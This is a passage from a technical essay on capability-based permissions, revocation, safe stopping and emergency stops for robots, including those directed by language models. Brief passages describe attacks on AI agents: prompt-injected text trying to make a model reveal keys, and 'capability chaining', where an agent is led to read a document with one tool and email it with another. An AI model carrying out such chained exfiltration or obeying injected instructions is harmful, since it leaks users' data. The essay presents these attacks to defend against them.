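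Anyone who steals the helper's token can grasp with the robot until 10:07. A condition that ties the token to one network connection removes some of this risk. Another option is a *third-party caveat*, which requires fresh proof from a different service. For the cup errand, the planner could require the building's login service to confirm that the employee at desk 4 is still signed in. The planner creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the condition, one for the login service and one for the gateway. After checking the employee's login, the login service uses its copy to build a second macaroon, which might be valid for only 30 seconds. The program presents both macaroons, and the gateway uses its own copy of the key to check the second. The gateway needs no prior arrangement with the login service, but the robot must be able to reach that service, so the token no longer works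 offline.

Madden lists the lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use macaroons. In a building with robots from two manufacturers, one manufacturer's robots might not accept the other's tokens, even if both used the same HMAC function.

### A navigation server as a confused deputy

A navigation server accepts a destination, plans a route and drives the robot's base there. Suppose it has permission to drive anywhere in the building and accepts goals from any program. The cup program has no permission to enter the server room, but it sends the room's coordinates as a goal. The navigation server drives the robot there using its own permission, just as Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file. The cup program's narrow grant has no effect because no component checks it.

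The remedy is to make the caller send its capability with the goal and to remove the navigation server's general permission to drive. The server plans a route and presents the caller's capability to the permission gateway, which opens a session only if the grant covers the whole route. The cup program's capability doesn't cover the server room, so the gateway doesn't open a session.

Handing over a capability is risky because the navigation server could keep it and use it later. The cup program should narrow it first, for instance to "walk, to desk 4 only, within two minutes". If the capability is a macaroon, the program can do this itself by adding three conditions. The server then can't use the capability to operate the gripper or go back to the kitchen.

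Capabilities don't protect against every mistake in the navigation server. Suppose a courier program with permission to enter the server room sends a goal at the same moment as the cup program. If the navigation server tries each capability it holds until one works, it may use the courier's capability to carry out the cup program's request. Miller and colleagues warned about this error, and the server's programmers have to prevent it by storing each goal with the capability that came with it.

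Like any location-based rule, this remedy still depends on an accurate map and position estimate, and on an actuator gateway that keeps the robot inside the permitted region. If the server kept its general permission and checked each caller's capability itself, all of its code, including the route planner, would become part of the trusted computing base.

An interface that takes object references can rule out the bad request. Any program can send coordinates to a navigation server, just as the word processor described earlier could use any file path. If the server instead accepted only references to places, a cup program with references to the kitchen and desk 4 would have no way to request the server room.

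Designers often choose paths to avoid the delay of following references one at a time, which can take several network round trips. In an example from Cap'n Proto, opening a directory, opening a file, reading its size and reading its data takes four round trips, or four seconds over a satellite link where each takes one second. Cap'n Proto lets the program send all four calls together in one round trip, because later calls can refer to the results of earlier ones before those results arrive. A robot program could similarly send "find the white cup" and "grasp whatever that search returns" together, but the gateway would still have to check the second call once the search had identified an object.

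### Tokens for AI agents in 2026

People delegate tasks to AI agents, which delegate parts of them to other agents, and several 2026 proposals use capabilities to limit the permissions passed on. Subramanian and Sengupta's AI travel agents carry signed tokens that name the holder. A service can ask the agent to sign a random string with its private key, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it. The keys stay in a separate software module, outside the text that the language model processes, so a malicious instruction in that text can't make the model reveal them. A robot directed by a language model could use both protections as they are.

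Their example also separates tentative actions from final ones. The agents first receive tokens that let them reserve flights and hotels but not pay for them. When the traveller approves the plan, the coordinating agent cancels these tokens and issues new ones for the purchases. Similarly, a robot could receive one token to pick up a full cup and carry it to the sink, and need a second to pour it out.

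The approach to withdrawing permissions transfers less well to robots. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that withdrawing a token is extremely hard or even impossible if services check it entirely offline. They think an online check is usually worth the delay, and otherwise suggest tokens that agents must renew about every five minutes. A robot walking at 0.8 m/s can cover 240 metres in that time, so an expiry time that suits a hotel booking may be far too long for a robot heading towards a person. Their paper proposes a design and reports no measurements.

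Zhang's working system, PunkGo, checks and records the actions of AI agents on a personal computer. It refuses anything that a grant doesn't list, which avoids the problem of forgotten conditions in macaroons. An agent can pass on part of its grant to another agent, but only a human can create a new agent. The median action took less than 1.3 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a command such as "grasp the cup" but too slow for every cycle of a 1 kHz control loop. PunkGo uses name patterns to specify permitted targets, such as all files in a folder. A robot's owner can list rooms this way, but a limit such as staying at least half a metre from any person needs measurements. PunkGo also doesn't defend against someone with full control of the computer, so a robot that used it would need to prevent other software from gaining that control.

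### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, study the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Their catalogue of attacks includes "capability chaining", in which an attacker gets an agent to use tools in sequence that are harmless by themselves. For example, an attacker can steal a document by getting an agent to read it with one tool and email it with another. None of the three test suites they compared fully covers this attack.

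The malicious Labrador app described by Finnicum and King works in a similar way, but this can also happen without an attacker. Suppose the office robot has permission to put a bottle of descaler on the kitchen counter, to fill the white cup from a bottle on the counter, and to carry the cup to desk 4. Each request is within the grant and each motion is safe, but if the robot fills the cup from the wrong bottle, it delivers descaler to somebody who expects water.

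The narrowing rule can't prevent this, because $A(C)$ is a set of single actions and the danger comes from their order. Splitting the work between two programs doesn't necessarily help. A cleaning program could put the bottle on the counter, and a delivery program could later fill the cup from it, even though neither program holds all three permissions. An owner also can't review every combination in advance, because a robot with 20 skills has 8,000 possible sequences of three calls, even before counting the different objects and places involved.

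Narrower terms remove some of these sequences. "Fill the cup from the water jug" would prevent the accident if the robot recognises the jug. For the rest, the gateway needs a record of earlier actions so that it can refuse to deliver a drink in a cup that has held descaler. Acharya and Gupta's proposed architecture includes a comparable mechanism for data, which tracks where information came from and where it may go. They estimate that the whole architecture would cover 91 per cent of the threats in their own catalogue, but this figure is theoretical. Tracking liquids would be harder than tracking files, because files can only be copied through software, whereas a person can refill a cup when the robot's camera is pointing elsewhere.

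## What happens when a permission ends while the robot is moving?

When an operating system revokes a program's access to a file, it refuses the next read or write, and the file stays as it was. A robot that is walking when its permission ends has momentum, may have only one foot on the floor and may be carrying a full cup. Some component has to bring it to a stop, which takes time, space and more motor commands.

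*Revocation*, the withdrawal of a capability before it expires, doesn't determine what the robot should do next. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, give the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If the robot stopped halfway because somebody had withdrawn its authorisation, the stop could injure the patient. Eide and Holt treat withdrawing authority and stopping the machine as two separate decisions.

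### Stopping without cutting the power

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Stop category | What the machine does | Effect on a legged robot carrying a cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | It falls, probably with the cup |
| 1 | Slows down under control, then loses power | It comes to a stand, then collapses unless it has sat down first |
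| 2 | Slows down under control and keeps its power | It stands still and holds the cup |

Cutting the power is a dependable way to stop most industrial machines, because they coast or brake to a standstill and stay there. A walking robot needs power to keep its balance. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) call this difference the "fail-passive gap". They compare their humanoid work cell with a conventional Siemens emergency stop, in which two monitored switches cut the power. The calculated rate of dangerous failures for that pair is about 1.45 per billion hours. The humanoid uses balancing software in place of the switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software, so Ding and colleagues don't claim a certified safety level for the complete system.

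Balance also limits when a humanoid can stop. If the order to stop comes while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first, because an abrupt halt can cause a fall. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define the *safe-stoppable envelope* as the set of states from which a given fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable posture without a fall or a forbidden collision.

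Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, measured how often such a stop works in simulation. Their learned stopping controller succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 m/s, and the limit of recoverable states was around 2 to 3 m/s. Their system makes two separate estimates of whether the robot can stop upright. If either is unfavourable, the robot falls with its joints damped instead of trying to stay upright.

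An owner can therefore count on withdrawing a permission only while the robot can still stop. A speed limit in the grant helps keep the robot able to stop and reduces the energy of a collision.

Eide and Holt propose ending the permission gradually. The robot loses its full authorisation but keeps a smaller, predefined one. It slows down, continues to the nearest safe intermediate state, such as the patient sitting with support, and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody takes over in time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop. A category 0 stop is only for serious events, such as a collision. They haven't tested the sequence or set time limits for its steps.

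The weakness of this proposal is that a robot may keep moving after somebody has told it to stop. If the program that has lost its permission can decide what counts as a safe intermediate state, it can finish the forbidden task. The grant should therefore specify how the robot should stop, and a trusted skill should carry this out. The office robot with the white cup, for example, could stand still and hold the cup until a person takes it.

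### Leases and watchdogs

If the owner cancels an errand from a phone but the wireless connection fails, the robot may not receive the cancellation, and an ordinary permission then remains valid until its expiry time. A *lease* is a permission that lapses unless its holder uses or renews it within a set time, so it ends even if no cancellation arrives.

The length of the lease is a compromise between tolerating lost messages and stopping the robot quickly. Suppose a lease lasts half a second and the owner's system renews it every tenth of a second. The robot can then miss three renewals in a row without stopping, but at 0.8 m/s it may walk 40 centimetres after the last renewal before it starts to brake. A lease of 0.15 seconds would reduce that to 12 centimetres, but a single lost message would stop the robot in the corridor.

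*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) uses leases to reserve parts of the robot. Spot's software also uses leases to decide which program controls Spot. Each lease in *RegenHarness* has an owner and an expiry time, and two skills can't hold exclusive leases on the mobile base at once. Wang and colleagues warn that such a lease is only a coordination record, not an emergency stop. If software gave the base to another skill the moment a lease expired, the new skill could take over a robot that was still moving, so they require confirmation before the handover that the robot has stopped or is holding safely. Their reference software doesn't yet wait for this confirmation. It releases the lease when the call to cancel a skill returns, which is safe only if that call waits for the motion to end.

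A *watchdog* is a timer that triggers a predefined response unless a regular message resets it, so it can supply the physical action that a lapsed lease lacks. In Ding and colleagues' cell, a safety controller sends messages over a wireless network to a Unitree G1 humanoid. If the messages stop for longer than a set time, at most 192 milliseconds, the robot comes to a balanced standstill. The researchers broke the connection in four ways, including disconnecting an antenna and stopping the controller, and tried each three times. The robot stood still within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials and never fell. These results are encouraging, but 12 successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in five.

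The watchdog must keep working when the software above it crashes. The capOS design for a robot vacuum cleaner would put it on a separate microcontroller, so that the wheels stop if capOS fails. The designer also has to choose in advance how the robot responds to a revoked capability, for example by holding position, going to neutral or stopping. Neutral may suit a wheeled robot on a level floor, but on a ramp the robot could roll away.

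### How far the robot travels before it stops

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a robot moves at speed $v$, takes a time $t$ to detect that its permission has ended and begin the stop, and then brakes at a constant rate $a$. It travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it comes to rest. Let $t$ be 0.15 seconds and $a$ be 1 m/s². At 0.8 m/s, the robot covers 0.12 metres before it brakes and 0.32 metres while braking, a total of 0.44 metres. At 1.6 m/s, the two parts are 0.24 and 1.28 metres, a total of 1.52 metres. Doubling the speed makes the stopping distance about three and a half times as long, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

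A forbidden zone needs a margin at least this wide, since a robot that begins to stop at the boundary will come to rest inside. Like the measured distance from people, it also has to allow for a position error of $e$ metres and a reading that is $\tau$ seconds old. If the robot's outermost part is $r$ metres from its centre, the robot must begin to stop when the measured distance from its centre to the zone falls to

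$$m = r + e + v\tau + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

| Part of the margin | At 0.8 m/s | At 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own size, $r$ = 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Position error, $e$ = 0.1 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Movement since the reading, $\tau$ = 0.1 s | 0.08 m | 0.16 m |
| Stopping distance | 0.44 m | 1.52 m |
| Total | 0.87 m | 2.03 m |

Here $v$ is the speed towards the zone, so a robot walking parallel to the wall of a closed room needs much less space than one heading for its door. An outstretched arm increases $r$.

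A robot can get closer if it slows down on the way, as the Robotarium's robots do near a wall. If $s$ is the distance left after subtracting $r$ and $e$, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = -a(t+\tau) + \sqrt{a^2(t+\tau)^2 + 2as}$$

With half a metre left, the robot in this example may approach at 0.78 m/s, and with 10 centimetres left, at 0.26 m/s.

No margin helps if the owner closes an area while the robot is inside it. If the owner closes the corridor for a confidential conversation, a robot that stops there remains within earshot. The owner's terms must therefore specify whether the robot should stop, leave by the shortest route, or switch off its microphone and wait.

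Measured stopping times are longer than 0.15 seconds because they include braking. The robot in the example takes 0.95 seconds to stop from 0.8 m/s. Ding and colleagues found that their humanoid took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop after receiving the order, and put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. That total is consistent with a network delay of 39 milliseconds. With the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, it would be closer to 1.27 seconds.

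They use the total to place a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone entering the cell. The standard ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard at

$$S = KT + C$$

where $K$ is 1.6 m/s for a walking person, $T$ is the total stopping time and $C$ allows for how far a body part can reach through before the beams detect it. With 1.1 seconds, $KT$ is 1.76 metres, and with 1.27 seconds it is 2.03 metres. The whole cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, in which case its own speed shortens the time available.

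### The gap between check and use

A permission can also become invalid before the robot moves, during the *gap between check and use* (the time between testing a condition and acting on the result). For example, an operator might approve a trip and then cancel it while the robot waits for a lift. A planner that works from the old approval will still send the command.

*NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses version numbers to catch commands issued under an old permission. Its system combines a language model that plans routes with a learned policy that drives the robot. Each movement command carries the version number of the permission it was issued under. When the system revokes or replaces a permission, the number goes up, and a filter on the robot rejects commands with the old number. Queued waypoints and late replies from the language model therefore can't restart the robot.

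One experiment tested this on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with a laser scanner that could revoke the permission when it detected an obstacle. In one version of the system, the alarm took effect at the next regular control step, and planning and movement alternated. In another, the alarm revoked the permission immediately, and planning continued during movement. Each version had 30 trials per scenario.

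| Measure | Alarm waits its turn | Alarm revokes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt, 95th percentile | 1.84 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| Missed stops | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Trials in which the robot accepted an outdated command | 8 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Successful resumption after the stop | 60% | 80% |

Zhou and colleagues tested a real robot and counted a halt only when independent measurements showed that it had slowed below a set speed. But the version check should make it impossible for the robot to accept an outdated command, so even one trial where this happens suggests a gap between the design and the working system. With only 30 trials, zero missed stops is also compatible with a true rate of missed stops of up to about 10 per cent.

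A version number shows that a permission is current. It doesn't show that the motion about to start is the one somebody approved.

### A loaded excavator and a closed site

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied both problems on a simulated excavator of about 30 tonnes. As of October 2026, the study was among the most detailed tests of what happens when a machine loses permission during a motion. An operator approves a dumping site, a planner proposes an action, and trusted software generates the motion. The operator may then close the site while the machine is swinging towards it with more than a tonne of soil in its bucket.

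After checking a proposed motion, the gateway issues a lease that the machine can use once. The lease's cryptographic tag, much like a macaroon's, binds the approval to the following terms.

| What the lease binds | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| The action: skill, destination, target and speed | A switch to another destination |
| The exact generated motion | A swap for another motion, even one that would be permitted under its own approval |
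| The current version of the mission's rules | Use of an approval after the operator has changed the rules |
| The operator's capability | Use after the operator has revoked it |
| The measured starting position and the tolerated drift | A start from a posture too far from the approved one |
| An expiry time and a one-time number | Late or repeated use |

The tolerance is necessary because a machine holding a full bucket moves slightly while it waits. When the motion starts, every joint must be within $\rho$ of its first position in the approved motion. This tolerance came to between 0.096 and 0.115 radians, or about 6 degrees. The software calculates $\rho$ from how close the planned motion comes to the limits of the joints and hydraulic cylinders, and subtracts a reserve for the gaps between the points it checks. In the tests with a loaded bucket, the machine drifted by up to 0.0033 radians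 in all 52 delayed starts, so a gateway that required an exact match would have refused them all.

Just before the motion starts, the gateway rechecks the lease, the operator's current permission and the measured joint positions. It locks the relevant records during this check, so a revocation can't arrive between the check and the start. It then marks the lease as used and releases the motion to the controller.

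While the machine moves, a monitor checks every 10 milliseconds whether the permission is still valid and whether the joints are within $\rho$ of the planned motion. If either check fails, the software calculates a stop. For each joint, it uses a polynomial of time $\tau$:

$$u(\tau) = c_0 + c_1\tau + c_2\tau^2 + c_3\tau^3 + c_4\tau^4 + c_5\tau^5$$

Six conditions determine the six coefficients. The stop must begin with the planned position, velocity and acceleration at that moment, and end at a chosen position with zero velocity and acceleration. The software tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds and uses the shortest that passes its checks at 41 points. It also curls the bucket back if necessary to keep the soil in.

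Heydari Shahna and colleagues prove that every motion that starts under this procedure matches an approved action and an approved motion, under the current rules and a valid permission, with the joints within tolerance. They also prove that each lease starts at most one motion. The monitor detects a loss of permission within 10 milliseconds. If the software then finds a stop that passes the checks, the stop begins after the further time needed to compute and install it.

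The guarantee assumes that attackers can't forge the tags or find two inputs with the same digital fingerprint. It also assumes that the clock, the position measurements, the motion generator and the motion checker are trustworthy, that only the gateway can send commands to the actuators, and that no revocation can overlap with the check before the start. The guarantee covers detecting the loss of permission and beginning the stop, but not bringing the machine to rest by a certain time or keeping the soil in the bucket.

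The researchers first tested the gateway's decisions on 552 attack cases and 120 harmless ones. The gateway allowed no unauthorised motion to start and refused no harmless requests. A version that ran the full checks only at approval, then checked only that the token was genuine, unexpired and unused, let 120 unauthorised motions start. All 120 involved a change after approval, such as a revocation or a different target. A version that required an exact match with the starting state blocked every attack but also refused 24 harmless requests because the tool had drifted by 4 millimetres.

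In the excavator simulation, the researchers closed the site at ten moments in each of four digging conditions. If the site closed before dumping began, the supervised excavator dropped no soil there. The table gives the worst results for closures during dumping, and for separate closures while the machine was still swinging towards the site.

| Response when the site closes | Most soil dropped on the closed site | Peak swing torque, share of nominal limit | Time to settle after a stop during the swing |
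|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, with no checks after the start | 1.23 m³ | No stop | No stop |
| Freeze the planned position | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 6.3 s |
| Computed stop with the bucket curled back | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 2.1 s |

A computed stop without the extra curl dropped up to 0.51 m³ of soil. Every method dropped some, partly because some soil was already in the air when the site closed.

Freezing the position kept the most soil in the bucket. During the swing, however, it meant stopping a heavy moving arm immediately. The swing motor ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the arm swung back by as much as 24.9 degrees, compared with 0.05 degrees for the computed stop. Because the soil and torque figures come from different phases of the work, a machine might do best with a computed stop while swinging and a freeze while dumping, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

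The computed stop is gentle but takes space, with a planned arc that reached 33 degrees. If an excavator's bucket were 8 metres from the machine's centre, for example, it would travel about 4.6 metres, so nobody should stand just beyond the permitted area.

The study's main limitation is that the simulation paused the excavator while the software calculated each stop. This calculation took a median of 142 milliseconds, and a real machine would keep moving during that time. At an illustrative 0.5 radians per second, it would swing another 4 degrees, so the calculated stop would begin from a position the machine had already left. A safety calculation also needs an upper limit on the calculation time, which a median doesn't provide. A real controller could keep a recently computed stop ready, but somebody would have to show that this works on hydraulic machinery.

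The perfect score in the attack test also has limits. The researchers designed both the gateway and the attacks, and 48 of the 552 attacks couldn't have produced an unauthorised start under any of the gateways they compared. Attackers who could observe the gateway's decisions and adapt also failed in all 5,120 attempts, which is better evidence. But the tests excluded direct access to the actuators, and the excavator stood on a fixed base. The guarantee assumes that position readings are correct and that there is no second route to the hydraulics.

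### Who may resume the task

A robot shouldn't restart automatically when a danger ends. In Ding and colleagues' cell, a person has to clear the light curtain or release the emergency stop and then confirm the restart at a control panel. Zhou and colleagues require fresh sensor data and a new permission. When the simulated excavator's site reopened, the old lease stayed invalid. The software generated a new dumping motion from rest, and the gateway checked it and issued another lease. All 96 supervised runs finished their task this way.

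The old approval isn't enough because circumstances may have changed during the stop. Somebody may have taken the cup from the gripper or parked a trolley in front of desk 4. Ding and colleagues also note that an interruption during handling may leave the workpiece in an uncertain position.

Whoever restores the permission should have authority over the reason it ended. The division below is a proposal for the office robot.

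| Why the permission ended | Who may allow the task to resume |
|---|---|
| The errand ran out of time | The operator, with a new grant within the owner's terms |
| The owner closed the corridor | The owner reopens it, and the operator then approves the rest of the errand |
| Somebody pressed the emergency stop | A person inspects the area and releases the button, and the operator then approves the rest |
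| The robot behaved unexpectedly | Whoever is responsible for its safety, after finding the cause |

The planner can request a new permission but mustn't approve its own request, because it could then reverse any decision to stop it. A brief pause while somebody walks past doesn't end the permission, so the robot may resume by itself if its grant allows for such pauses.

Eide and Holt propose a longer process for restoring authorisation to a machine that lost it because of a serious fault. At first, a person confirms each consequential action before the machine carries it out. The machine then works under full supervision for a set period, and an audit must establish the cause of the fault before the machine regains its authorisation. They argue that permanent suspension would give operators a reason to hide faults. The process would be reasonable after a robot has injured somebody, but excessive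 after a cancelled coffee errand.

### An emergency stop that needs no permission

An emergency stop must work even if the permission system fails. The permission gateway may have crashed, an attacker may control it, or its rules may be causing the robot to do something dangerous. The person nearest the robot may also be a visitor with no account. capOS requires that an emergency stop not depend on a model, a network, a command shell or a logging service. It should not depend on the permission gateway either.

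On a wheeled robot, an emergency stop button can cut power to the motors directly. A legged robot needs its balancing software to stay upright while stopping, so its emergency stop has to rely on some software. A designer can still connect the button directly to the balancing controller, bypassing the planner, the gateway and the wireless network. If that controller doesn't respond, separate electronics can damp the joints so that the robot falls as gently as possible.

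Stop messages sent over a network need more caution. Eide and Holt warn that an attacker who falsifies monitoring data could force a machine into a dangerous stop, for example while it is lifting a patient. A remote stop message should therefore carry proof of its sender, but anybody should be able to use the stop button on the robot. If the network fails, the watchdog stops the robot.

The emergency stop also doesn't replace other protection, because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. Ding and colleagues treat it as a supplement to the light curtain and the layout of the cell. Zhou and colleagues kept an independent operator stop active throughout their trials and counted every operator intervention as a failure of the system under test.

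## Do existing robot platforms enforce such permissions?

Several robot platforms already enforce permissions, but these are usually much broader than the grant for the cup errand. To compare the platforms, we need to know what a permission covers, whom the platform identifies, whether anyone can narrow or withdraw the permission, and whether a program can command the motors without it.

### Accounts and leases on Spot

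Programs control Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, over a network, and most of its services require a login. The company's *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), which covers version 4.0 of the software, describes two roles. An administrator can configure the robot, while a user can only operate it, for example by driving it or sending it to a location. A *payload*, such as an extra computer mounted on Spot, can have its own credentials. Once someone with an account approves the payload, it receives renewable access tokens that last 12 hours.

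Neither role sets different permissions for different places, such as a kitchen and a server room, or for different objects, such as a cup and a phone. The roles also don't seem to separate permission to use the camera from permission to move the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Understanding Spot Programming* gives a sample list of services in which the camera, navigation, lease and software-stop services all require the same type of login token. An owner who wants a program to receive pictures but never drive the robot would need some further control.

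Orbit, the company's fleet management software, offers more choice. Administrators can assign people different sets of permissions and create temporary accounts that expire at a chosen time. Version 5.0 added access levels customised to each user's role, according to The Robot Report. These settings control what people can do in Orbit, but they don't grant each program on a robot permissions specific to its current task.

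A program needs a lease as well as a login to move Spot. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes a tree of resources. The "body" lease covers the whole robot, with separate resources below it for the arm, the gripper and "mobility" (the legs). Each resource has one owner at a time. Services that move the robot check the lease sent with each command, while services that only read information, such as camera images, don't require one.

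A lease contains a list of whole numbers. Suppose a tablet controls the robot under lease [5], and the cup errand program then takes over with lease [6]. The program delegates the walk to Spot's navigation service by adding a number, creating the sub-lease [6, 1]. The navigation service adds another number when it passes a command to the service that moves the legs, creating [6, 1, 1]. If the tablet then sends a command under [5], the robot rejects it because 6 is higher than 5. The errand program can also override its own delegate, since a command under [6, 2] takes precedence over one under [6, 1]. Zhou and colleagues' version numbers work similarly, and both methods prevent an old command from taking effect after a new controller takes over.

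A Spot lease resembles a capability in that it names a resource, its holder presents it with each command, and the holder can pass on all of it or only one part, such as the gripper. But a capability must also be unforgeable. Boston Dynamics lists checks that a lease is current, covers the right body parts and starts with a number that the robot issued. It lists no signature check and no comparison with the sender's login, so the system appears to rely on programs not to forge leases.

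A program can also take a lease by force. Boston Dynamics provides a call for this and states that only a human who knows what they are taking control of should use it. The rule is sensible, because a person with a tablet must be able to take the robot away from a faulty program, but it is only a convention. DroneDeploy, whose software agent can operate Spot, documents an "acquire" service that forcibly takes the lease if another client owns it, so any program that calls it can displace whoever had control.

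Boston Dynamics says leases are meant to stop accidental commands from disturbing the current owner's application. Leases do this well, but they determine only who controls the robot, not what the controller may do. The cup errand needs the legs, arm and gripper, so its program would hold the lease on the whole body. That lease would not restrict the program to the kitchen or the white cup, or limit its speed to 0.8 metres per second or its force to 20 newtons.

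Spot accepts some limits of this kind, but as settings in a command. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* describe one setting that forbids the robot to use stairs and another that selects how it plans a route. With strict path following, Spot stays within 0.25 metres of the recorded path. The default planner may deviate by up to 1.5 metres, and an experimental long-range planner by up to 6 metres. Boston Dynamics advises caution with the long-range planner because the robot may walk into a hazardous or undesired area.

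If the owner had permitted the robot to use only the corridor, a 6-metre detour could take it through the meeting next door. The program that sends the command chooses the planner, so the planner setting protects the owner only if the program selects a suitable one. For the setting to work as a permission, a component that the program doesn't control would have to lock it or check the route.

### Who renews the lease?

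A program that holds a Spot lease has to check in regularly. If it stops, the lease becomes "stale" and another program may acquire it. According to Boston Dynamics' programming guide, after too long without a check-in, the robot sits down if it can and then powers off.

The program that controls the robot sends these check-ins, so they can show that the program has crashed or lost its connection, but not that the owner has changed their mind. A malicious program could keep renewing its lease indefinitely. In the office robot example described earlier, the owner's system renews the lease, so the permission ends when that system stops. On Spot, an owner who wants to end an errand has to act, for instance by taking the lease with a tablet.

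A newer mechanism lets a program specify what the robot does if the two lose contact. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records an event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts to return automatically after 15, turns off its motors after 25 and shuts down after 60. If its last command was still valid, a robot walking at 0.8 m/s could cover 12 metres before the automatic return began. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* therefore recommends sending short-lived commands and continually resending them, so that the robot stops soon after a fault.

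Programs can add and remove these policies at any time. This is convenient for developers, but it means a policy isn't necessarily a limit the owner has imposed on the program. The program must not be able to change or disable a watchdog that enforces the owner's permission.

Spot's software stop has a similar weakness. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, one or more registered devices or programs, known as endpoints, must keep answering small challenges from the robot. Any endpoint can cut motor power at once, or have Spot stop and sit down first. If an endpoint doesn't answer in time, the robot loses motor power. Through version 3.2, the motors wouldn't start without this service, but since version 3.3 customers have been able to operate Spot without it.

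A program can replace Spot's whole list of emergency-stop endpoints. The robot then cuts motor power until the new endpoints check in, so the replacement can't go unnoticed while Spot is walking. Afterwards, the program may be the only endpoint left, and the person who had a stop button on their laptop loses it. Boston Dynamics cautions that the endpoint system is a networked software mechanism and not a hardware emergency stop. It therefore can't replace an independent stop button.

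### A licence for the joints

Most Spot programs use high-level calls. Through the command service, a program can tell the robot to sit, stand, move to a position or move at a given velocity, and the robot computes the footsteps. Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* describes a separate interface for commanding each joint. This interface requires a special licence. It was introduced in version 4.0.2, and Boston Dynamics calls it experimental.

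Through this interface a program streams commands, ideally 100 to 333 times a second. For each joint it can send a desired position $q_d$, a desired velocity $\dot q_d$, a desired torque $\tau_d$ and two gains, $k_p$ and $k_v$. The robot measures the actual position $q$ and velocity $\dot q$ and applies the torque

$$\tau = k_p(q_d - q) + k_v(\dot q_d - \dot q) + \tau_d$$

Suppose a joint is at rest 0.1 radians short of its target position, and its target velocity is zero. With $k_p$ at 60 newton-metres per radian and $\tau_d$ at 4 newton-metres, the robot applies a torque of 10 newton-metres.

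The robot limits requested positions and torques to what its hardware can withstand, and the interface requires each command to have an end time, after which the robot stops executing it. If a program sends commands 333 times a second and sets each end time 50 milliseconds ahead, a command lapses after about 17 missed messages. A program can also set a maximum joint velocity, above which the robot declares a fault and enters a safety state. This helps careful developers, but the limit is optional and the program chooses its value, so a hostile developer can avoid it.

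The licence applies to the robot as a whole. The published steps require a developer to connect to a licensed robot, enable joint control and start streaming, and they mention no further approval for individual programs. If a laboratory uses one licensed Spot for gait research in the morning and deliveries in the afternoon, the licence alone doesn't stop the delivery program from controlling the joints. Boston Dynamics suggests using the interface to deploy trained machine-learning policies, among other uses, so more programs may need this access.

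Franka Robotics separates the two levels more strictly in that its apps can't run while the research interface is active, so the robot never has to combine commands from both. But the researcher's computer then has exclusive control of the arm and hand, and the separation doesn't limit what it does with them.

### Programs and channels in ROS 2

Spot's software comes from one manufacturer, but developers using ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, assemble a robot's software from many programs called *nodes*. Nodes exchange messages through named channels called *topics*. For example, a navigation node might publish speeds on a topic named `/cmd_vel` ("command velocity"), and the software that drives the wheels would subscribe to it.

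By default, anything that can reach the network can join a ROS 2 system. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) describes tools that switch on the security features of DDS, the messaging system underneath ROS 2. Each participant then needs a certificate that proves its identity and a signed file that lists its permissions. Developers write the permissions in ROS 2's own terms, and the tools translate them for DDS. Once the owner enables access control, a node can publish and subscribe only to the topics its file allows.

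The permissions belong to an *enclave*, a group of programs that share credentials and permissions. An enclave can be as small as one process or as large as a whole fleet. Developers often run several nodes in one process to save time and memory, and those nodes must share an enclave. If one of them may publish on `/cmd_vel`, a fault in any of the others can also move the robot. This is ambient authority, since each node gets the permission merely because of the process it runs in. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest giving the planning software its own enclave, separate from those for perception and control, but they acknowledge that users get little help in deciding how to divide programs into enclaves.

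Writing the files by hand would be tedious, so SROS2 can generate a policy from the topics a running robot's nodes use. The researchers tried this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, with standard software for mapping and navigation. The tool takes a snapshot, so it can miss short-lived events such as a request to start a task. Developers then have to run the robot under the new policy, check the log for denied access, add the missing permissions and try again.

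This procedure finds the permissions a program uses, which may not be the ones it should have. If a delivery program published on a topic it didn't need while the tool was monitoring it, the generated policy would allow it to continue. Someone still has to read the policy and ask why each line is there, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues include such an audit in their method. They also allow wildcards where topic names change, for instance when robots join and leave a fleet, and each wildcard makes the permission broader.

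### What a rule about velocity leaves out

A rule in SROS2 can allow the delivery program to publish on `/cmd_vel`, but it can't restrict what the messages contain. On a wheeled robot, such a message typically gives a forward speed and a turning speed. A command to drive straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second is the same message whether the robot is in the corridor or at the door of the server room, whether it is empty or carrying a full cup, and whether its path is clear or somebody is standing in it.

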